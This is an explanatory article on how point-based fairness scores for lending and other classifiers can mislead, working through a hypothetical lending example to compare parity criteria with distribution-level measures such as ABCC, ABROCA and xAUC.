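# How fairness scores based on averages and point predictions can mislead, and what distributional and uncertainty-aware checks add

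## What fairness scores measure and what makes them point-based

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently, and what to do when they do. Banks, employers and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a scan. To check such a model, an auditor computes a fairness measure, a number that compares the model's behaviour between groups. A typical measure is the gap between the approval rates for women and men. People often call the model fair when the gap is close to zero, but that conclusion relies on several assumptions that can't be seen from the number alone.

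### From features to a decision

A lending model starts from features, the recorded facts about an applicant: income, debts, missed payments. During training, software adjusts the model until its outputs match, as closely as possible, what happened to past borrowers. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a total $z$, and squeezes that total into the range between 0 and 1:

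$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The result $s$ is the applicant's score, here an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. Other models, such as ensembles of decision trees, also produce a score but calculate it differently.

To turn a score into a decision, the lender chooses a threshold $t$. In the usual notation, the decision is 1 (yes) if the score is at least $t$ and 0 (no) otherwise. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) also uses this notation. With a higher threshold, the lender rejects more people who would default, but also more who would repay. The familiar American consumer credit scale runs from 300 to 850 rather than from 0 to 1, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016)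 gives 620 as a common cutoff for prime-rate loans.

Leaving group membership out of a model's features is called "fairness through unawareness". Hardt and colleagues reject this approach because the remaining features often predict the group, as a postcode can predict ethnicity. Auditors therefore examine the model's outputs for each group.

### A lending example

Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,200 applicants from two groups, using a threshold of 0.5. Suppose also, for now, that the lender knows which applicants would repay. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

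| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 100 |
| Repayers whom the model approves | 400 | 80 |
| Non-repayers whom the model approves | 100 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 500/1,000 = 0.5 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 0.8 | 80/100 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.2 | 20/100 = 0.2 |

Here, a positive outcome is repayment and a positive decision is approval. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate is the share of non-repayers who get one. The base rate, the share of a group with a positive outcome, is 50% in both groups.

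### The parity criteria

Write $D$ for the decision, $Y$ for the outcome and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

The model passes, at 50% each. An auditor can check this without knowing who repaid, which is useful because reliable outcome data are often missing in practice (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*).

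Demographic parity compares only approval rates, which is also its main weakness. A different model could approve all 500 people in group A who would repay and, in group B, only the 100 who would not. Approval would still be 50% in each group, and the gap would still be zero. Hardt and colleagues, building on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, warn that something like this can happen without ill intent when a lender has little data on one group and so chooses badly among its members. They also object that if the groups repay at different rates, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would violate demographic parity.

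Their alternative was to compare like with like. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Equalised odds requires this and equal false positive rates as well:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

A perfect predictor always satisfies both. The model in the table also does, with one rate at 0.8 in both groups and the other at 0.2 in both. The perverse model that lends to group B's defaulters fails badly, with a true positive rate of 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

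### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths convention

Real models almost never meet these equations exactly, so auditors report how far a model falls short. They can subtract one group's rate from the other's or divide one by the other.

| Criterion | As a difference (0 is parity) | As a ratio (1 is parity) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Gap between the approval rates | Lower approval rate ÷ higher |
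| Equal opportunity | Gap between the true positive rates | Lower true positive rate ÷ higher |
| Equalised odds | Larger of the true positive gap and the false positive gap | Smaller of the two corresponding ratios |

In the lending example, every difference is 0 and every ratio is 1. Researchers use differences more often. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, reports all three criteria as absolute gaps, where zero means perfect parity.

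Ratios owe their popularity to the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines dating from 1978. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of applicants from one group and 38% from another, the ratio is 0.76, which generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the second rate were 40%, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, which generally would not. Fairness researchers adopted the calculation as a general convention, for lending and medicine as much as for hiring, although US credit law never adopted it. The rule's standing in employment law is now in doubt. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has dropped the guidelines from its own rules after the Justice Department called them unlawful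 in a June 2026 opinion.

The 80% rule used in research is simpler than the legal guidelines it comes from. Under the guidelines, a smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The formula that Bian and You list as the "80% rule" only checks whether a ratio is at least 0.8. That ratio is always the marginalised group's rate divided by the privileged group's, so a disparity against the privileged group passes however large it is. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, so they cover disparities in both directions.

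For differences, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a similar convention of accepting anything below 0.1, which it says is a research convention and not a legal standard. The ratio and difference conventions can give opposite results for the same model. Approval rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 0.05, which passes, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails. Rates of 90% and 75% differ by 0.15, which fails, but their ratio is 0.83, which passes. Ratios also depend on whether the auditor compares approvals or rejections. Approval rates of 95% and 90% have a ratio of 0.95, which passes easily, but the matching rejection rates are 5% and 10%, so members of one group are twice as likely to be refused a loan. The difference is 0.05 either way.

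A ratio near 1 can accompany worse treatment for every group. Narla took loans from the Lending Club platform and applied a common repair tool, which sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise their rates. The models predicted default, so a higher rate is worse for borrowers. Before the repair, one model flagged the lowest income quartile 2.78 times as often as the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, in data where 20% actually defaulted. Some of that increase is probably not due to the fairness constraint, since the tool also chose its thresholds for a different accuracy target. In a second set of loans, to agricultural businesses, the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, while the demographic parity difference across all business types more than tripled,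 from 0.009 to 0.031. Reports that give a ratio should also give the underlying rates.

### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

The lending example passes everything at once partly because both groups have the same base rate. Change that and the criteria pull apart. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. Approvals come from repayers and from non-repayers, so

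$$\text{approval rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

If equalised odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

$$\text{gap in approval rates} = (p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, which a lottery could also do. Bargh and colleagues give this proof.

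Suppose only 60 of group B's 200 applicants would repay, a base rate of 30%, and the true and false positive rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The model now approves 48 repayers and 28 non-repayers, or 38% of the group, against 50% in group A. The gap is 0.12 and the ratio is 0.76, so the model fails both conventions on demographic parity while satisfying equalised odds exactly. Requiring equal approval rates moves the disparity to the error rates. In a hypothetical mortgage case from Bargh and colleagues, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. If a bank shortlists 30% of each group and includes 70% of the repayers in each, its false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young workers.

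Another conflict involves calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed outcomes. In each group, about 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 should repay. A lender might also want repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and non-repayers likewise. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed a similar incompatibility for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. The altered lending example shows the same kind of conflict, since 80% of the people approved in group A would repay, but only 48 out of 76, or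 63%, in group B.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race, to calculate how much a lender would earn under different fairness rules. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did under the single threshold, and demographic parity reversed this imbalance. The data are old and the percentages depend on the assumed cost of a default, so they are not a guide to lending today, but they show that different definitions of fairness can lead to quite different lending decisions.

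None of these conflicts affects the original version of the lending example. Its equal base rates are the best case for the parity criteria, so any remaining problem with a verdict of "fair" must have another cause.

### What a gap of zero takes for granted

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, call the usual criteria "point-based" because auditors compute them from point predictions and ignore how much those predictions could vary. The label also fits measures that use a single threshold or produce one number without an error margin. A measure that is point-based in the full sense has all three features.

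The zero in the lending example applies only to the threshold of 0.5. It would still be zero if every approved applicant in group B scored barely above 0.5 while those in group A scored near 0.9.

A fairness score is also a single estimate from a finite sample. Group B's true positive rate is based on 100 people who repaid, and another 100 from the same population might well have given 0.75 or 0.85. Hardt and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside, arguing that the necessary rates can be estimated very accurately when groups are reasonably balanced. That is reasonable with 300,000 credit records, but not with 200 applicants.

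The third sense, which Kuzucu and colleagues had in mind, is that the table counts each prediction as if it were certain. Suppose the lender trains five equally plausible models and averages their scores. One applicant gets 0.6 from all five, while another gets scores ranging from 0.3 to 0.9 that also average 0.6. Each counts as one approval in the table, although the second applicant's loan depends heavily on which model the lender uses.

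Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty behind a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome or in the recorded features, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Someone who has watched a coin land ten thousand times knows that heads comes up half the time but still cannot predict the next toss. In lending, two applicants can have identical files, and one of them later loses a job. More files like theirs would not help the lender tell them apart, but a new feature, such as job security, might.

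Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. It shows up when equally plausible models disagree. Someone new to a city who asks three neighbours how long the drive to work takes may hear twenty, thirty-five and fifty minutes. After a month of driving, the newcomer knows the typical time, but traffic still varies from day to day, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A lender likewise knows little about a group it has seldom served, so group B, with a fifth as many applicants as group A, is an obvious place to look for epistemic uncertainty.

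Besides these three things, fairness scores assume that the recorded data are correct, an assumption unrelated to being point-based. If the lender's files wrongly list some of group B's repayers as defaulters, every rate in the table that uses repayment is wrong, and the gap can still be zero. Hardt and colleagues caution that the measurement of the outcome may be unreliable or biased, and that satisfying their criterion does not prove fairness.

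An auditor can test the four assumptions one at a time. The threshold is the easiest to start with because its test needs only the scores the model has already produced.

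## Comparing whole score distributions instead of one threshold

In the lending example, every gap is zero at a threshold of 0.5. Whether the gaps stay at zero when the lender moves the threshold depends on the applicants' scores, which the example has left open until now. Suppose they look like this:

| Score | Applicants in group A | Share who repay | Applicants in group B | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
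| 0.2 | 250 | 10% | 0 | – |
| 0.4 | 250 | 30% | 100 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 250 | 70% | 100 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 90% | 0 | – |

At a threshold of 0.5, these scores reproduce the earlier approval and error rates. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, but group A's scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, while everyone in group B scores either 0.4 or 0.6.

Suppose the lender runs short of money and raises the threshold to 0.7. It still approves a quarter of group A, including 225 of the 500 repayers, but it approves nobody in group B. If it lowers the threshold to 0.3 instead, it approves everyone in group B but only three-quarters of group A.

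| Threshold | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 100% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The scores are not calibrated probabilities. Applicants who score 0.8 repay 90% of the time, and those who score 0.6 repay 70% of the time in group A and 80% in group B. The lender can still use the scores to rank applicants within each group, but the poor calibration matters when judging whether the disparity at 0.7 is unfair.

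### Measuring the distance between two groups' scores

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, used cases like this one to argue against the usual measures of demographic parity. ΔDP is the standard symbol for the demographic parity gap, and researchers calculate it in two ways. One is the familiar gap in approval rates at a single threshold. The other ignores the threshold and compares the groups' mean scores, where $S$ is the score:

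$$\Delta DP_c = |E[S \mid G=A] - E[S \mid G=B]|$$

If two groups have identical score distributions, the gaps in their average scores and acceptance rates must both be zero. Equal averages alone don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. In a small example from Han and colleagues, four members of one group score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9, while all six members of the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model accepts one in five of the first group and everyone in the second. Even when both gaps are zero, the distributions can differ, as they do in the lending example, where the groups have equal means and equal approval rates at 0.5.

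Han and colleagues therefore call a zero gap necessary but not sufficient for demographic parity. Their claim depends on a stricter definition than the usual one, in which the scores themselves must be independent of the group. The lending model fully meets the usual definition as long as the threshold stays at 0.5.

They propose two distribution-level measures in place of the gaps. A density curve $f(x)$ is a smoothed histogram that shows how common each score is. A cumulative curve $F(x)$ shows what share of the group scores $x$ or less. The measures are the areas between the two groups' curves:

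$$\text{ABPC} = \int_0^1 |f_A(x) - f_B(x)|\,dx \qquad \text{ABCC} = \int_0^1 |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|\,dx$$

ABPC, the area between the density curves, ranges from 0 to 2. The lending example has only four possible scores, so it has no density curves, but the equivalent calculation adds up the differences between the groups' shares at each score. The difference is 0.25 at each score, so the total is 1.0, half the maximum.

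ABCC, the area between the cumulative curves, runs from 0 to 1 and is easier to interpret. The share of a group scoring above $x$ is $1 - F(x)$, so the distance between the cumulative curves at any point is the gap in approval rates for a threshold there. ABCC is therefore the average approval gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the lending example the gap is 0.25 for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, zero between 0.4 and 0.6, 0.25 again between 0.6 and 0.8, and zero elsewhere:

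$$\text{ABCC} = 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.10$$

Statisticians have long used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest distance between two cumulative curves, to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Here it is 0.25, which is the largest approval gap that any threshold could produce.

ABCC is also the same thing as the Wasserstein-1 distance, sometimes called the earth mover's distance. Picture each group's scores as a pile of sand spread along the line from 0 to 1. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting the amount of sand times how far it moves. To turn group A's distribution into group B's, a quarter of the sand has to move from 0.2 to 0.4 and another quarter from 0.8 to 0.6. Half the sand moves a distance of 0.2, so the total is 0.10. In general,

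$$\int_0^1 |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|\,dx = \int_0^1 |F_A^{-1}(u) - F_B^{-1}(u)|\,du = W_1$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the score at rank $u$ in a group, so that $F^{-1}(0.9)$ is the score that 90% of the group do not exceed. The two integrals measure the same area, one in vertical slices and the other in horizontal slices. The horizontal slices pair people of equal rank in the two groups and average the differences between their scores.

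A person who scores 0.6 would pass 60% of the thresholds between 0 and 1, so a group's mean score equals its approval rate averaged over all thresholds. The gap in means is therefore the average of the signed approval gaps, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the lending example, +0.05 for group A at high thresholds cancels −0.05 at low ones. ABCC averages the sizes of the gaps, so nothing cancels. The gap in means is never larger than ABCC, and the two are equal only if the same group has the higher approval rate at every threshold where the rates differ.

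Unlike ABPC, ABCC accounts for how far apart scores are. *Decision-centric fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one group has more people at one score and fewer at another. ABPC is the same whether the two scores are 0.75 and 0.9 or 0.85 and 0.9, but ABCC is three times as large for the first pair because those scores are three times as far apart. De Vos and colleagues prefer ABCC because a small shift in scores affects decisions at fewer thresholds than a large one.

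The same property makes ABCC sensitive to the scale of the scores. Suppose the lender moves every score halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.2 becomes 0.35 and 0.8 becomes 0.65. The order of the applicants and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but ABCC falls from 0.10 to 0.05. ABPC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance don't change. Han and colleagues wanted their measures to be unaffected by this kind of rescaling, but they proved it only for ABPC. An auditor comparing two models by ABCC should therefore check that the lower value isn't just the result of a narrower range of scores.

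However, ABCC is easier to estimate than ABPC. An auditor can draw the cumulative curves directly from the data, but must choose how much to smooth the density curves. With $N$ people in the test data, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for ABCC and more slowly, in proportion to $N^{-4/5}$, for ABPC.

### Debiased models under the new measures

Han and colleagues used these measures to re-evaluate some common methods for making models fairer. They trained three kinds of neural network on census data: a plain one, a regularised one and an adversarial one. Training penalises the regularised network for any gap between the groups' mean scores. The adversarial network trains alongside a second network that predicts a person's group from their score, and it learns to produce scores that make this prediction difficult. The results below are averages over ten runs for predicting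 whether people have a job, with men and women as the groups.

| | Plain | Regularised | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.78% | 81.57% | 77.71% |
| Gap in positive predictions at 0.5 | 5.49% | 1.02% | 1.15% |
| Gap in mean scores | 6.73% | 0.39% | 0.82% |
| ABPC | 42.18% | 22.40% | 3.67% |
| ABCC | 7.12% | 3.30% | 0.97% |

Regularisation removed 94% of the gap in mean scores but only 54% of ABCC. One would expect this when a training method targets the same measure researchers use to judge it. The regularised and adversarial networks look about equally fair when judged by the gap at a threshold of 0.5, but the adversarial network's ABCC is less than a third of the regularised network's.

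The older measures don't always fail like this. When the same researchers used recent census data to predict whether people had a high income, again comparing men and women, regularisation reduced both the gap in means and ABCC to 1.60%. The two measures also agreed to two decimal places for the plain networks, in both the recent income data and an older census dataset, whether the groups were defined by race or by gender. One group must then have been ahead at practically every threshold, so differences didn't cancel out in the gap in means. Cancellation may be mostly a problem in models that someone has already tried to make fairer.

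Reducing the distance can also make a model much less accurate. A model that gives everyone the same score has an ABCC of zero but is useless. On Adult, a set of 1994 census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, the adversarial network reduced the gap between men and women in positive predictions to 0.31%, but its accuracy was only 76.34%. About 76% of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would do nearly as well. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy. That is true if the goal is equal score distributions, but that goal is open to dispute.

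### Comparing scores among people with the same outcome

Equalised odds has a distribution-level version too. Instead of comparing everyone in group A with everyone in group B, the auditor compares repayers with repayers and non-repayers with non-repayers, and asks whether the score distributions match:

$$P(S \le x \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(S \le x \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

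If they do, equalised odds holds at every threshold. A simpler check compares only the groups' average scores within each outcome. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistical language R, offers this check under the names "balance for the positive class" and "balance for the negative class". Kleinberg and colleagues found that requiring these averages to be equal is incompatible with calibration when base rates differ.

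In the lending example, even these averages show the problem. Repayers average 0.64 in group A and 0.56 in group B, while non-repayers average 0.36 and 0.44. The scores therefore separate repayers from non-repayers less well in group B. Pooling the outcomes hid this because group A's average is higher among repayers but lower among non-repayers. ABCC is 0.10 for repayers and also for non-repayers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance among repayers is 0.45, because 45% of group A's repayers score 0.8 and none of group B's do.

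Another approach uses the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-repayer, counting ties as half. A perfect score has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. In the lending example, the AUC is 0.85 for group A and 0.80 for group B.

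Comparing AUCs has the familiar drawback that differences can cancel. If the model separates good and bad borrowers better in group A at strict thresholds and better in group B at lenient ones, the ROC curves cross and the areas may be equal. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, avoids this by measuring the area between the curves:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 |\text{ROC}_A(v) - \text{ROC}_B(v)|\,dv$$

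where $\text{ROC}(v)$ is a group's true positive rate when its false positive rate is $v$. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) gives crossing curves as the reason for the measure. It has become popular in educational research, and *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) mentions its use with models that predict course grades. In the lending example the curves touch at the point for a threshold of 0.5 and never cross, so ABROCA is simply the difference between the AUCs, 0.05.

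But ROC curves leave out the thresholds. Suppose the lender subtracted 0.15 from every score in group B. Nobody in the group would reach 0.5, so its approval rate would fall from 50% to zero. The order within the group would stay the same, so its ROC curve would not change and ABROCA would still be 0.05. ABROCA measures whether the model ranks people equally well within each group, not whether the groups face the same standard.

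Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure that compares people across groups. Their xAUC is the probability that a positive case from one group outranks a negative case from the other:

$$\text{xAUC}(A,B) = P(S_{A,\,Y=1} > S_{B,\,Y=0})$$

They subtract xAUC(B,A) from this to get a signed disparity. If higher scores bring benefits, a positive value means group A gains at group B's expense because group A's deserving members, its undeserving members, or both rank higher.

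Kallus and Zhou tested the measure on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developers had defended it partly on the grounds that its AUC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on 6,167 defendants, with higher scores for people less likely to reoffend. The AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants, at 0.737 against 0.701. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outranked white defendants who reoffended in only 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% when the races were reversed. In a set of 1,000 German credit records, the corresponding figures were 70.8% for creditworthy borrowers under 25 and 80.2% for older ones, but this gap is much less certain because the standard errors were 3 to 5 percentage points.

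In the lending example, xAUC is 0.825 in both directions (again counting ties as half), so the disparity is zero. Group B's repayers lose as much from their low scores as its non-repayers gain from their high ones. xAUC can therefore miss that one group's scores are less informative, as it does here, while ABROCA detects it. xAUC does detect when one group's scores are consistently lower, which ABROCA may miss.

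Kallus and Zhou also warn against treating every xAUC disparity as unfair. When base rates differ, even a well-calibrated score tends to rank one group higher on average, which creates a disparity. Calling that disparity unfair assumes that people who don't reoffend should face similar risks of misranking in both groups, however common reoffending is in each.

### Making the distributions equal

Some researchers try to remove the distance as well as measure it. Strong demographic parity requires equal approval rates at every threshold, which is equivalent to an ABCC of zero. Han and colleagues credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Ray Jiang and others, who proposed achieving it either by adding a Wasserstein penalty to logistic regression during training or by adjusting a finished model's scores.

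One way to adjust finished scores is to use a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of several distributions. The method finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in both groups, and assigns the person the average of the two scores, weighted by group size. People keep their order within their group, apart from ties, and both groups' scores follow the same distribution. In the lending example, group A has five times the weight of group B.

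| Rank within the group | Score in A | Score in B | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Second quarter | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Third quarter | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Top quarter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.77 |

At a threshold of 0.7 the lender now approves 25% of each group. But the 100 people in the top half of group B all had the same original score, and equalising the distributions adds no information about them, so the method has to pick 50 of them at random. Of those 50, 80% would repay, compared with 90% of the people approved in group A, and 40 of the 50 not picked would also have repaid. Scores in real models rarely tie exactly, but when a model has little information about a group, ranking people with nearly equal scores may not be much better than picking at random.

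### Comparing the reasons behind the scores

Two groups can have identical score distributions even when the model arrives at their scores in different ways. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), two doctoral theses based partly on joint work, therefore compare distributions of feature attributions. An attribution is the amount that one feature adds to or subtracts from a person's score. The usual method, Shapley values, comes from game theory and divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the features.

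Suppose the average score is 0.5 and two applicants each score 0.6. For the applicant in group A, income adds 0.2 and address history subtracts 0.1. For the applicant in group B, income subtracts 0.1 and address history adds 0.2. If this pattern held for everyone, the groups could have identical score distributions, and every measure described so far might be zero. Ferrara gives this kind of cancellation as the reason to look at the attributions.

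The test trains a second classifier, the "equal treatment inspector", to predict each person's group from the attributions alone. If its AUC is reliably above 0.5, the attributions depend on the group, and the model fails the test. The test doesn't require outcomes, so a lender could run it on new applicants before making any decisions, which is the situation Mougan Navarro's thesis addresses.

The standard is very demanding. Shapley values add up to the score (minus the average), so if the attributions are independent of the group, the scores must be too. A model can therefore pass only if it also satisfies strong demographic parity. Suppose a lender applies one simple formula to everybody, with the same number of points for each extra pound of income, and incomes differ between the groups. The attributions for income will then differ too, and the inspector will detect the difference. Ferrara's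 definition counts this as unequal treatment because it covers indirect dependence through proxies. The lender could reply that equal treatment means applying one formula to everyone.

### When only some thresholds matter

De Vos and colleagues accept that a single threshold is fragile, but they consider ABPC and ABCC too strict. A company with a fixed budget for customer retention will only contact the customers who seem most likely to leave. Differences among customers with low scores affect nobody, and forcing those scores to match can make the useful predictions worse. They therefore calculate the area only from the lowest threshold that the company might use, $\tau$, upwards:

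$$\text{ABCC}_\tau = \int_\tau^1 |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|\,dx$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, this area is 0.05 in the lending example. A lender that will never set a threshold above 0.6 could also leave out that part of the range. The area would then be zero, so the original conclusion about approval rates was right for that lender.

To test their approach, De Vos and colleagues trained neural networks on two sets of customer records and on the Adult income data. They penalised some networks for differences between groups across the whole range of scores, and others only for differences among each group's top scores. Among those top scores, the narrower penalty gave better combinations of fairness and predictive performance. In one of the customer datasets, they also added bias by changing some outcomes for one group. With little added bias, the two penalties performed about equally, and the narrower one's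 advantage grew as the bias and the threshold increased. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they judged both kinds of network only on the top scores, which the narrower penalty targets.

The argument depends on the lender knowing its future thresholds. Han and colleagues point out that colleges change their admission standards as the number of applicants changes, and doctors may lower the threshold for a diagnosis when a patient has a family history of the disease. A lender's threshold can change with its funding. Lenders also use scores to set interest rates, as Kallus and Zhou note, and then there is no single yes-or-no threshold. If the lender in the example offered its best rate to people scoring 0.7 or more, only group A would get it, even though both groups had the same approval rate.

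### When risks differ between groups

A more fundamental objection is that equal score distributions are the wrong target if the groups' risks really differ. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. ABCC is always at least the gap between the groups' average scores, so for calibrated scores it is at least the difference in base rates. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, any calibrated score has an ABCC of at least 0.20.

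In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) use diabetes screening to illustrate the harm of ignoring this. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, as medical researchers had suggested, would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would equalise the rates at 75%. But members of both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would not be screened and some white Americans at low risk would be screened unnecessarily.

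Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The margin is the threshold, and a common idea of fairness is that everyone should face the same threshold on actual risk. Approval rates and error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that does the most good for the people affected violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Strong demographic parity is stricter than demographic parity, so meeting it also means giving up some of that good in almost every case.

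The problem can arise even when base rates are equal. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that two groups can have the same average risk but different spreads, as in the lending example. The spread depends on how well the features predict the outcome. Most people's estimated risks are near 0 or 1 if the features predict it well, and close to the group's average if they predict it poorly.

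A model can reach parity between groups by throwing information away. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this with the COMPAS data, where the false positive rate at a fixed risk threshold was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into increasingly large subgroups and gave every member the subgroup's average risk. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, little better than chance. Black defendants would then be selected for detention largely by chance instead of by risk.

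The same trick can be used to discriminate. A bank that judged everyone by postcode alone could have calibrated scores and still refuse good borrowers in poor areas, because it would ignore the incomes and credit histories that set them apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. So when one group's scores bunch together, it helps to ask what information about that group the model lacks or ignores. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations and two real datasets, and recommends better data over statistical adjustment.

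Whether the lender in the example treats group B fairly at a threshold of 0.7 depends on the applicants' actual chances of repayment, so the inframarginality argument doesn't settle the question. Group A's top applicants repay 90% of the time, and group B's top applicants, all of whom the lender refuses, repay 80% of the time. If the lender needs at least an 85% chance of repayment to break even, it applies the same standard to everybody and its decisions are correct. If it needs only 75%, it is turning away 100 people in group B who meet its standard.

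If the standard is a 75% repayment rate, the fault is in the calibration. The lender could correct this by replacing each score with the actual repayment rate, so that group A's scores become 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and group B's become 0.2 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.75 would then approve 25% of group A and 50% of group B, and everyone approved would meet the standard. ABCC would still be 0.10, the same as before the lender corrected a real injustice, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether one exists.

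### Finding out which group loses

ABCC has no sign. If group B's scores were group A's scores lowered by 0.1, ABCC would also be 0.10, but group B would not have a higher approval rate at any threshold. In the actual example, group B has a lower approval rate at strict thresholds and a higher one at lenient thresholds. Auditors can distinguish the two cases by reporting the signed gap in means next to ABCC, since the gap is 0.10 in the first case and zero in the second. A plot of both groups' approval rates at every threshold is more informative than any pair of numbers.

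*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a "pointwise outcome test", which estimates how often people with a given score have a positive outcome in each group, also using data from people with similar scores. If group B's members repay more often than group A's at the same score, the scores understate group B's creditworthiness. The test then takes a weighted sum of the signed differences across score levels. In the lending example, group A repays 10 percentage points more often at 0.4 and 10 points less often at 0.6, so with equal weights the total for those two levels is zero, although the lender could see what to correct from the individual differences.

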